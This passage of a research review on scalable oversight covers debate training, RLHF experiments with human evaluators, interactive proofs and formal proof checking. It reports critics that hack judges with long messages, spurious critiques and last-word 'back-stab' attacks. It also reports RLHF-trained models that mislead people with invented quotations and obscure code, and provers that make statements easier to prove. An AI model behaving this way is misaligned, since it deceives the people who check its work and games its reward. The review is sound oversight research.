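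Kenton and colleagues also told the critic to mislead the weakened judge. The critic invented arithmetic errors and bluffed, and training did not correct this. The judge became less accurate, although the prover still improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic. Training seems to have removed only the dishonesty that lost votes. The researchers call this a mild test and leave to future work models that learned to deceive during earlier training.

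### A critic that hacks the judge

In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer messages and won almost every debate. The judge tended to favour longer text, and the critic learned to exploit this. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post with the same title as the paper, add that the prover's accuracy collapsed. When the critic wins every vote, correct and wrong solutions get the same reward, so the prover can't learn from it to produce correct ones.

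This failure is the opposite of the baseline's. A prover that hacks the judge damages soundness by getting wrong answers accepted, while a critic that hacks it damages completeness by getting correct answers rejected. Kenton and colleagues think hacking the judge is probably the normal result of debate training unless the rules restrict the players.

They tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on critiques and rebuttals, with a penalty that grew with the number of words over the limit. The private reasoning had no length limit. Training went similarly under all three limits. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, but the prover's accuracy remained stable.

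A short critique, however, may leave no room to explain a subtle error. This is made worse by the judge's instructions, which are to decide whether the final answer is correct. A critic that finds a faulty step has not shown that the answer is wrong, since flawed reasoning can still reach a correct answer. The judge may then have to solve the problem itself, which is much harder than checking one step.

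Another experiment suggests that the critic can recognise more errors than it can get the judge to act on. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic on solutions from a frozen model, using the known answers. When they rewarded it for its own verdict on each solution, it learned to classify the solutions fairly well. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy or too hard to change.

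Brown-Cohen and Kenton are not very worried about a critic that lies, because a developer would use only the prover's first solution after training and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case regardless of the truth. This is reasonable as long as the critic's lies don't distort the reward too much. But the prover and critic share the same weights, so the released model has also had a lot of practice at misleading a judge.

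### A similar experiment with a different result

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a prover and critic in much the same way. The prover became more accurate with a critic than without one, but the judge got worse. In the runs where the critic spoke twice, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

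The critic had learned to strongly condemn every solution, for instance by repeating that it was incomplete and not a proof. Wells and colleagues call this the spurious-critique strategy. When the critic spoke twice, it often called the solution correct in its first message and then attacked it in its second, when the prover could no longer reply. They call this the back-stab strategy.

The prover could still improve because the judge rejected wrong solutions more often than correct ones. Even if a judge rejects 80% of correct solutions and 95% of wrong ones, a correct solution gets an average reward of 0.2 and a wrong one 0.05, so training favours correct answers. If the critic keeps improving, this difference can disappear, as apparently happened in Google DeepMind's runs without a word limit.

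Several differences could explain why the judge held up in one experiment and not in the other:

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prover and critic | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Problems | Similar to AIME, with clear room for improvement | The two hardest levels of MATH, which the model could already mostly solve |
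| Private reasoning | No set limit | At most 768 tokens |
| Critique | At most 50, 100 or 150 words | At most 768 tokens, or very roughly 550 words |
| Critic's messages | One | One or two |

Kenton and colleagues think the MATH problems were too easy for the model, and that the short reasoning limit weakened it artificially. Easy problems could also encourage the critic to bluff. If a prover is right 90% of the time, an honest critic deserves to win at most one debate in ten, so a critic can win much more often only by attacking correct solutions.

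Wells and colleagues largely blame the critic having the last word, but the length of the critiques seems at least as important. Google DeepMind's critic also had the last word in the main experiment. When it had no word limit, it dominated the debate too. The two studies therefore agree more than their headline results suggest. Nobody has tested this explanation by changing only the word limit in Wells and colleagues' experiment.

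Their evidence is also preliminary. The published comparison uses one random seed, and they had put more effort into the debate prompts than into the baseline prompts. Accuracy rose in every version, including the one without a critic, so the runs never reached the collapse that a critic is supposed to prevent. When they replaced the judge with the same model as the debaters, that model also rejected more correct solutions over time, but the increase was slower and smaller.

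### When a critic helps without training

Testing critics takes much less compute if no models are trained. *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight* (Elasky and Nakasako, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which provers defend their solutions unopposed, and reported mostly negative results. The judge was less accurate with debate in 11 of 16 comparisons and more accurate in only one. It was usually at least as accurate when it saw the solutions without any arguments.

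The worst results came from debates between two provers with separate solutions. On programming tasks, with GPT-5-mini as both provers and GPT-5-nano as the judge, the judge accepted wrong solutions 30% of the time without arguments, 39% with consultancy and 90% with debate. When both provers were wrong, each answered the other's objections confidently, and the judge seems to have acted as if at least one of them had to be right.

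Three months later, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reported better results with stronger models, one prover and a critic that could agree or disagree with the prover. The table shows the improvement over consultancy in macro-F1, an average of how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. The last two columns come from a review of debates where the judge's verdict was right, and show how often the judge worked through the problem itself.

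| Prover and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
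| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The Qwen3.5-122B result fell to +7.3 with a simpler judge prompt but was still clearly positive. In the three successful pairings, the critic lowered the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 points, and the judge rejected about as many correct answers as before.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic. The two conditions always appeared together, so the five pairings can't show whether both are necessary. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later summary with an added maths test, the same three researchers say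 that the judge has to be above a certain level of ability.

Rebuttals made almost no difference. The judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases in the successful pairings. This fits Google DeepMind's finding that a rebuttal helped only the weakened judge.

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) comes closer to training. The group sampled 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, then simulated training by selecting those that did best with the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the arguments, and a smaller model judged them with a single "yes" or "no". On programming questions, selecting solutions against the judge alone raised the prover's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the loss of accuracy, but selecting the most persuasive critiques added almost nothing over an ordinary critic.

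If this result holds in real training, a developer could use a fixed critic and avoid most of the problems caused by critics that hack the judge. But in Google DeepMind's preliminary runs, frozen critics did no better than having no critic, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to train with the prover. The results may differ because picking the best of 10 or 20 solutions gives a prover little chance to find a fixed critic's blind spots, while a full training run gives it thousands of chances. Arcadia Alignment tested only 28 questions in its main experiment and says it can't tell from its results whether improving the critic helps.

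One of its examples also shows that a critique can win with a faulty argument for the right verdict. A program used a simple formula to predict how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a network. A weak critique worked through several small cases without finding a failure, which left the solution with a 59% chance of winning. A stronger critique contained a case where the formula gives 6, gave the correct answer as 4, and reduced the solution's chance to zero. The correct answer is 5, so the judge was right to reject the solution but had accepted a wrong calculation.

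### Could any of these tasks hide a flaw from both sides?

These experiments probably did not produce the kind of obfuscated argument that defeated the physics debates of 2020. Such an argument has to be too large for either side to search. In all of these experiments, the prover wrote out its whole solution, and the critic could read every line. A competition maths solution has perhaps a few dozen steps, and Google DeepMind's critic could reason about them privately at any length. On the grid puzzles, the critic could compare the proposed rule with the examples.

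The closest case is another of Arcadia Alignment's programming questions. The program looked for the cheapest combination of machines by repeatedly narrowing a range, which works only if the cost falls to a single low point and then rises. Even the strongest critique did not include an input on which the program failed. The critic resembled the honest debater in the physics debates, who was fairly sure there was a mistake but could not demonstrate it. But this critic had identified the suspicious step, and anyone with a computer could check the program's results against an exhaustive search on small inputs.

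The theory of obfuscated arguments is mainly about debates that split a claim over many rounds. But Elasky and colleagues say the theory assumes one argument and one rebuttal, and so doesn't directly apply to their tests. Their tests instead avoid the problem because the answers are short and a program can check them.

Irving's complaint that experiments have been too weak to detect obfuscation therefore still applies. A fairer test would need a task where the full argument is too long to write down, so the prover has to summarise or split it and the critic has to choose where to look. Researchers would also need to know the correct answers, or they couldn't tell an obfuscated argument from an honest one that the critic had failed to refute.

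## People as the weak verifier

Google DeepMind and most other groups that trained provers used models instead of people as judges, so it matters whether people make the same mistakes as those models. OpenAI's timed trials with contractors gave mixed evidence on this. Later experiments suggest that people and crude automatic checks miss the same errors when they rely on the same shortcuts. But people and small models are often weak in different ways, so results from one may not apply to the other.

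### Models rewarded for looking right

Many developers train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the developers then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model trained this way learns to mislead people without being told to.

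Wen and colleagues trained two models with 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs, which counted as correct only if they passed every test in a set that averaged 34 tests. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators in a pilot study, who had mostly written two or three simple tests per program.

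People then judged answers the model gave before and after the training, without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 people had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct verdicts. Wen and colleagues had already dropped applicants who did badly during practice, including some who blindly agreed with the model.

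All figures in the table are percentages. The first two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | All verdicts that were wrong, before | All verdicts that were wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0 | 65.1 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7 | 70.2 | 40.8 | 48.2 |
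| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6 | 47.9 | 31.3 | 45.7 |

The models became hardly any more accurate, but people approved their answers more often. With the first reward model, the readers ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness does not explain their mistakes.

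However, most adults need around 15 minutes to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and these readers had three. The people who determined the correct answers had no time limit. The reading result therefore applies to people who could probably have found the answer themselves with more time.

### How the wrong answers got through

Before training, the reading model often argued badly for its wrong answers. It sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, or invented evidence that had nothing to do with the question. After training, it still invented evidence, but more convincingly. In one case it had to defend the claim that open-access journals would bring publishers more money. It made up quotations stating precisely how many billions of dollars open access would add to national economies. The evaluator agreed, citing the statistics, although gains to a national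 economy don't show that publishers would earn more. The trained model also picked out real but misleading fragments of the passage, and its errors about cause and effect were harder to spot.

The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching than the untrained model's, so evaluators found them hard to follow and relied more on testing. The programs also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test suite. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but the evaluator caught the error with the first test.

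This is probably the clearest case of people and an automatic check sharing a weakness. Training rewarded the model for passing simple tests, and people also wrote simple tests. A person's verdict on a program correlated more strongly with whether it passed the two easiest tests (0.59) than with whether it was correct (0.49). The correlation between two people's verdicts was only slightly higher (0.63).

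### A dispute over the training

The reading results are less convincing than they first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found two problems in the code. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could only judge whether an argument sounded right. The training code also cut each passage to about a tenth of the average passage length before showing it to the language model, which, according to GPT-4o, made 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer. The model could not learn to answer correctly, so it could raise its reward only by being more persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time and argued for it.

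They then corrected one of the two reading experiments. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. The newer model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original setup, accuracy had fallen slightly as the reward rose. When they brought back both problems but kept the newer model and the reasoning, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall. The original drop therefore depended partly on the older model or on the lack of reasoning before answering.

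Wen and colleagues defended both choices in a reply included in a version of the criticism posted on the discussion site LessWrong. They pointed out that cutting long texts is common in training software, and said they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. The second point is reasonable if the aim is to study a very weak verifier. But they presented the training as standard practice in their paper and did not mention either choice, so readers could not know how little of the text the models were given.

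Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. A model that is right 72% of the time could still have become more convincing when it is wrong, and nobody has checked. They also found a milder version of the problem in the programming task, where the code cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs. The length limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but they would be surprised if this explained most of the effect.

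Wen and colleagues gave good evidence that a model trained against a crude check can learn to fool people who had no part in its training, but much less evidence about how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. When they trained models on the correct answers instead, people accepted far fewer wrong answers than after training on the flawed rewards.

### Two debaters or one adviser

An opposing argument can help people who do not know the subject. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological topics, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and images of black holes. Each question offered a true statement and a false one. For example, one question asked whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research into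 them and then decided they were not viable. Participants chose a statement, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read the arguments and chose again. They were not allowed to look anything up.

In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement for three rounds, using at most 100 words a turn. Other participants had a single adviser, a copy of the same model that defended either the true or the false statement and answered their questions.

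| | Debate (92 people) | One adviser (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence before | 58 | 57 |
| Average confidence after | 68 | 73 |

The debates seem to have pushed people towards the truth, since 35% of those who had been wrong changed their minds, compared with 11% of those who had been right. Random switching would also have raised the group's accuracy, which started below 50%, but the two shares would then have been similar. With one adviser, 41% of those who had been wrong changed their minds, as did 44% of those who had been right. These people may have followed whichever statement the adviser defended, and they became much more confident without becoming more accurate.

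The benefit of debate was modest. People were still wrong more than 40% of the time, and the two groups' final accuracy was close enough that the difference could be chance. The direction in which people switched is better evidence of a benefit.

Combining several people's verdicts helped a little more. Carro and colleagues put participants who had read the same debate into groups of three after the fact and took a majority vote, which was right 62.5% of the time. Weighting the votes by confidence raised this to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate added nothing. These results are roughly what voting alone would produce, since a majority of three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time is right about 65% of the time. Voting cannot fix a mistake that most people make, and training a debater to win votes would favor arguments that cause such mistakes, though the debaters in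 this experiment had no such training.

### Model judges reading the same debates

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to eight models. Some judged from their own knowledge. Others were told to hold a particular belief about the general topic, and that belief was true in half the cases and false in the rest. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts before and after the debate for six of the models.

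| Judge | Own knowledge | Assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 → 90.4 | 51.5 → 52.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 52.5 → 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 50.3 → 60.1 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.9 | 53.8 → 60.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 79.0 | 52.3 → 50.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 → 47.5 | – |

The paper's title is too sweeping. When the models used their own knowledge, only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma-3-4B's decline were statistically significant. With assigned beliefs, the improvements for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were significant.

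The comparison with people is also uneven. Most of the models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so a debate could add little. The assigned beliefs lowered their accuracy to about 50%, but a model instructed to believe something false differs from a person who is mistaken. The model was told both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough. Among judges that started with a false general belief, people went from 20% to 44% correct after a debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 4% to 20% and GPT-5.2 fell from 17% to 6%. Some of that gap may come from how the models balanced the two instructions.

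Discussion had a worse effect on models than on people. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, an outnumbered copy switched to the majority's answer 26% of the time when it was right and 18% of the time when it was wrong. In groups of different models, outnumbered models switched more often when they were wrong.

### Can a small model stand in for a person?

A small model may be a weak judge because it cannot follow an argument, while an adult may follow the argument but lack the facts or the time. Without the debates, Gemma-3-4B answered more questions correctly than the participants did, but with them its accuracy fell to chance. Researchers who tested only this judge would have concluded that debate does harm, and those who tested only GPT-5.2 would have concluded that it helps.

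A model that stands in for human verifiers can also make a method look better than it is. In OpenAI's pilot, the small verifier became harder to fool while the contractors apparently became easier to fool. Google DeepMind's judge could solve two thirds of its competition problems without help, which few people could do. A critic that helped this judge might therefore be much less useful to an ordinary reader.

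No simple correction would therefore turn a model judge's error rate into a person's. Model judges are still useful for finding ways a training method can fail, because a prover needs thousands of verdicts to learn a trick. A developer who wants to know whether the final arguments mislead people has to test them on people, preferably people with the same knowledge and time as the eventual users.

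More time alone may not be enough. In the 2020 physics debates, even motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably identify the honest side. Wen et al. and OpenAI tested trained provers, but gave people ten minutes or less to judge them. Carro et al. tested people on questions they could not answer alone, but the debaters were ordinary models following instructions. Nobody has yet given people ample time to judge a prover trained to fool them on questions beyond their knowledge, which is the situation developers worry about most.

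### Questioning the prover

Participants with one adviser could ask it questions, but this did not make them more accurate. A question helps only if the person can check the answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* presents a theory of how a person with limited time and knowledge could question a model for a fixed number of rounds, but no people took part in its experiments. In its test of deception, Claude Haiku 4.5 played the person and accepted only 6% to 9% of the prover's wrong answers. The prover was told to deceive but was not trained against this verifier.

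Honest mistakes got past Haiku more often than deliberately wrong answers did. When the same prover gave its real answers to the same questions, 47 were wrong at first, and Haiku accepted seven (15%) unchanged. This is likely because a strong model's honest mistakes are mostly on hard questions, where Haiku cannot help either. The deliberately wrong answers covered every question, including ones Haiku could probably answer alone. A low rate of deception in such a test may therefore be due more to easy questions than to the verifier's questioning.

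Methods for detecting deliberate deception may also fail on deception that training produces unintentionally. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified the flawed programs of a model deliberately trained to sabotage code, but it did little better than guessing on programs from the model they had trained themselves. If a model does not represent its program as wrong, its internal activity may contain no sign of deceit to detect.

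### When the verifier does not know the subject

*Trust but Verify*, by the same three researchers, helps explain which errors questioning can catch. A verifier that doesn't know the answer can still ask how one step follows from another, so it can catch a wrong sign or a broken chain of reasoning. A false fact that the prover states confidently is much harder to catch, because the verifier has to know enough to doubt it.

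GPT-5.4-mini questioned the larger GPT-5.4 on graduate-level chemistry questions, many of which need several steps of derivation. Every answer the smaller model accepted without a change was correct, compared with 54% of the rest. But it accepted only about 15 of the 93 answers and rejected around 40 correct ones.

Results were worse on Humanity's Last Exam. Haiku accepted 32% of the prover's wrong initial answers unchanged and only 25% of its correct ones. The accepted answers were right 15.2% of the time and the others 22.3%, so a user would have done slightly better by trusting the answers Haiku did not accept, though the difference is small enough to be chance. *Trust but Verify* suggests that Haiku challenged claims it half recognised and accepted those it could not evaluate. People may well do the same, since it is hard to think of a good question about an unfamiliar subject. A stronger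 pair, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did much better on the same questions: 59% of the accepted answers were correct, compared with 31% of the others.

On the easier graduate-level questions, requiring Haiku to ask at least one question before accepting an answer reduced the share of answers it accepted from 77% to 65% and raised the share of accepted answers that were right from 84% to 90%. These tests assume an honest prover defending its best answer, so the requirement might not help against one trying to deceive.

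### Checks that a person can carry out

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* counts a question as evidence only if a false claim has a known chance of failing the check, whatever the prover replies. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement (for example, Lee's keynote and panel must not overlap), picks one at random, and compares the recorded times. If one of 100 requirements fails, each check has a 1% chance of finding it.

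People also make mistakes when they check. If the organiser does each comparison correctly 90% of the time, about 330 random checks must pass before the chance of accepting a bad schedule falls to 5%. Going through the whole list twice would take 200 comparisons and, if the organiser's mistakes are independent, would miss the conflict 1% of the time. Extra checks also make the organiser more likely to reject a good schedule. If every mistake led to a rejection, a schedule with no conflicts would pass 20 checks only 12% of the time.

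Small checks work better when each one has a good chance of exposing an error. To check a claimed product of two large matrices (tables of numbers), a person can redo the multiplication or use a shortcut called Freivalds' check. The person picks a random list of zeros and ones, multiplies it by the second matrix and then the first, and compares the result with the same list multiplied by the claimed product. A wrong product passes this check at most half the time. In the paper's example, a person who redoes the whole multiplication gets it right about 94% of the time, so the chance of accepting a wrong product is up to 6%. Five of the smaller checks take the same total effort and reduce that limit to about 3%, but they also lower the minimum chance of accepting a correct product from 94% to 91%.

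These figures for human reliability are assumptions. The paper proposes measuring them in an experiment where some people would check a claim in one go, others would check small pieces of evidence laid out in advance, and a third group would request the evidence from the model. But for a task as simple as the schedule, the organiser could avoid errors from fatigue by writing a short program to make all 100 comparisons.

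## Proofs checked by a program

A program that checks a schedule for conflicts by comparing times applies the same rules however long it runs and however persuasive the prover is. It hasn't learned from examples, so its reliability depends on whether those rules are right. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a "self-proving" language model, which gives an answer and then has to prove it to a checker of this kind, a short algorithm that people wrote by hand.

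### A checker for greatest common divisors

Their test task was to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, which is the largest number that divides both without a remainder. For 212 and 159 it is 53. Along with its answer y, the prover sends two whole numbers, a and b, which may be negative. The checker accepts if two conditions hold:

1. 212a + 159b = y.
2. y divides both 212 and 159.

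An honest prover can send a = 1 and b = −1. The checker then confirms that 212 − 159 = 53, that 212 is 4 × 53 and that 159 is 3 × 53.

A prover that claims 106 can meet condition 1, since 2 × 212 − 2 × 159 = 106, but 106 does not divide 159. A prover that claims 1 fails condition 1, even though 1 divides both numbers. Since 212 and 159 are multiples of 53, 212a + 159b is also a multiple of 53 for any integers a and b, so it cannot equal 1.

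The same reasoning works for any pair of numbers. A number that divides both cannot be larger than their greatest common divisor. A positive number that meets condition 1 cannot be smaller, because the greatest common divisor divides it. Only the right answer meets both conditions, so the soundness error is zero. Even a prover with unlimited computing power and the checker's code could not get a wrong answer accepted.

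Because this guarantee comes from arithmetic, nobody has to train the checker or estimate its error rate from a sample. The checker can also safely stay frozen while a prover trains against it. The neural verifiers in the earlier experiments all accepted some wrong solutions, which a prover could learn to produce. This checker accepts none, so the prover can earn more reward only by proving more correct answers.

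### Learning to write the proof

A sound checker is of little use if the prover can't produce proofs. Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer (6.3 million parameters) on pairs of numbers up to 10,000, and compared three ways of teaching it to prove its answers:

- **Transcript learning.** The model learns to imitate examples that contain the correct answer and valid values of a and b.
- **Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback.** The model writes its own answers and proofs, and the algorithm reinforces only those that the checker accepts. This works only if the model already succeeds sometimes, so they started from a model that had been through transcript learning and could prove fewer than half of its answers.
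- **Annotated transcript learning.** The examples also include intermediate steps of the Euclidean algorithm, which finds a and b by repeated division.

| Training | Correct answers (%) | Correct and proved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only, no proofs | 99.8 | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8 | 60.3 |
| Transcript learning, then reinforcement learning | 98.9 | 78.3 |
| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6 | 96.0 |

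The reinforcement learning run took more than a month on one graphics processor, while each annotated run took about 75 minutes. Each annotated model proved more answers than it could have if it had taken only as many steps as its examples contained, so these models did more than copy the steps they had seen.

The model with annotated training is slightly less accurate than the one that gives no proofs, but a user may still prefer it. Out of 1,000 answers, the model without proofs gets about two wrong, and the user can't tell which. The annotated model leaves about 40 answers unproved, most of them correct, but the user can rely completely on the other 960. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that this proof check happens each time the model answers a question, whereas researchers have mainly used prover-verifier games during training.

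This demonstration used an easy problem. The checker could have found the greatest common divisor itself with the Euclidean algorithm, though that takes more work than checking the proof. In principle the approach extends to every problem in PSPACE, if the checker can send random queries and a small soundness error is acceptable. But someone has to design a checker for each kind of question, and these training methods need a separate model for each kind.

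Transcript learning also needs valid proofs to imitate, which are hard to get for problems that nobody can solve efficiently. Amit and colleagues suggest choosing a solution first and building a problem around it. They warn that a model trained this way may learn patterns in how the problems were built instead of a general way to solve such problems.

### One checker for many theorems

A formal proof checker removes the need to design a new algorithm for every problem. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Leonardo de Moura developed the first version of Lean, now the best-known checker, at Microsoft in 2013 to prove programs correct. Mathematicians later began using it too, including Peter Scholze, who wanted to convince himself that a difficult result of his own was right.

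An author writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language. A small core program, called the kernel, checks that every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, earlier theorems and a few basic assumptions (axioms). Confident or careful wording doesn't affect this check, so in a formal version of the paint solution, the kernel would immediately reject the wrong division.

A proof can be enormous and nearly unreadable and still pass a program's check. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about where a particular function equals zero. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that the Lean proof ran to 17 million lines and passed several independent checks. Alpöge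 called his attempt at a version for people to read an "unreadable travesty of slop" and did not release one.

He also criticized the Lean code, calling it "full of garbage obviously", according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026). The code soon shrank to 300,000 lines, and to 76,000 in one very compressed version. The garbage had not affected whether the theorem was true. With Lean, a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can skip the proof and study the statement, but gets very little help in understanding why it is true. The mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł made this complaint about the Riemann proof.

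Such checks are becoming common. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* (2026) that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus had settled nine problems posed by Paul Erdős and fully formalised its proofs in Lean. OpenAI published a Lean proof with its disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how hard certain logic problems are. OpenAI's advisory panel of mathematicians has recommended that AI companies release Lean proofs with their results, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* (2026).

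### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes its formal statement, but someone still has to judge whether that statement matches the intended problem. If someone wrote the problem about Shawna's father in Lean and made Shawna five times as old as Aliya instead of three, Lean would accept a proof that her father is 75.

A dispute of this kind broke out in November 2026 over Yang–Mills theory, the equations that physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. One of the Millennium Prize problems is to prove that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and that it predicts no massless particles. An OpenAI model wrote a prose proof of existence in September. The company held it back until the Lean version was finished on October 16, according to an announcement that Peter Woit of Columbia University quotes in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026).

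Five physicists then checked that the Lean version, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* (2026) reports that they declared themselves satisfied on November 10, though they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page prose proof. Woit objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026) that the official description of the problem specifically excludes this weak form of existence unless the proof also establishes further properties. Arthur Jaffe, who co-wrote that description, was among the physicists OpenAI had chosen for the review, so unfamiliarity with the problem doesn't explain the disagreement. Running Lean again can't settle Woit's objection, which is about what was proved and would stand even if every line of the proof were correct.

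Le Duc and Liberti (2025), in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, designed a procedure to address this risk. One copy of GPT-5 writes a proof, and another criticises successive versions until it accepts one. The model then translates that version into Lean, and a person compares the assumptions and conclusion with the original theorem. If the person and Lean make no mistakes, the Lean proof is valid, although the prose proof may still contain errors. Le Duc and Liberti worried that people would rarely catch a wrong assumption in a proof labelled as formally certified, because they would trust the label. They warned readers not to treat any of their results as correct yet. The formalisation, done partly by hand, was taking much longer than they had expected.

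### Can models write the statements?

For a famous conjecture, many experts already know what the statement should be. A program usually has only an informal description, and someone has to turn it into a specification, a formal account of which outputs are right for each input. One exercise in HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, asks for a program that sorts every third element of a list, starting with the first, and leaves the rest alone. Given 9, 1, 3, 7, 8, 5, 2, it should return 2, 1, 3, 7, 8, 5, 9. A correct specification has three conditions:

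1. The output contains the same elements as the input.
2. Elements in the other positions don't change.
3. Every third element is in increasing order, with ties allowed.

Without condition 1, the output 0, 1, 3, 0, 8, 5, 0 would also count as correct. A prover could write a program that replaces every third element with zero and give a valid proof that it meets the specification.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, asked six models to write specifications in Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, for all 164 problems. To pass, a specification needed a formal proof that it allowed the correct output in each test case, with an average of about 756 cases per problem. The researchers also made small changes to correct programs to produce ten wrong outputs, and a specification failed as too permissive if a model could prove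 that it allowed any of them. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 46 passing specifications (28.05%), and DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, with two (1.22%).

These scores probably understate how well the models wrote specifications. The researchers also wrote a specification for every problem by hand and had experts review it. Gemini could prove that all the correct outputs satisfied the specification for only 50 of those 164 (30.49%), so most of the human specifications would have failed too. A correct specification that needs 756 independent proofs would pass less than half the time even if the model had a 99.9% chance of finding each proof. The six models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are much better at formal proofs.

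The test for permissiveness can also err in the other direction, by passing a specification that is too loose. A language model first judged whether the specification allowed each wrong output, and if it thought not, nobody looked for a proof. A loose specification could therefore pass because the model misread it, even though the proof checker is sound.

### When the prover controls the statement

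If a prover is rewarded whenever a checker accepts its proof, and it also writes the statement being proved, it can easily increase its reward by making the statement easier to prove. It can leave out a condition, or define a term so that nothing satisfies it, which makes every claim about it trivially true. If asked to verify a complicated program, it can write a simpler one without the parts that contained the bugs and prove that correct instead. Every step in these proofs can be valid, so a sound checker doesn't prevent the problem. The prover in Amit and colleagues' greatest-common-divisor experiment couldn't do this because they had fixed the question and the rule for accepting an answer.

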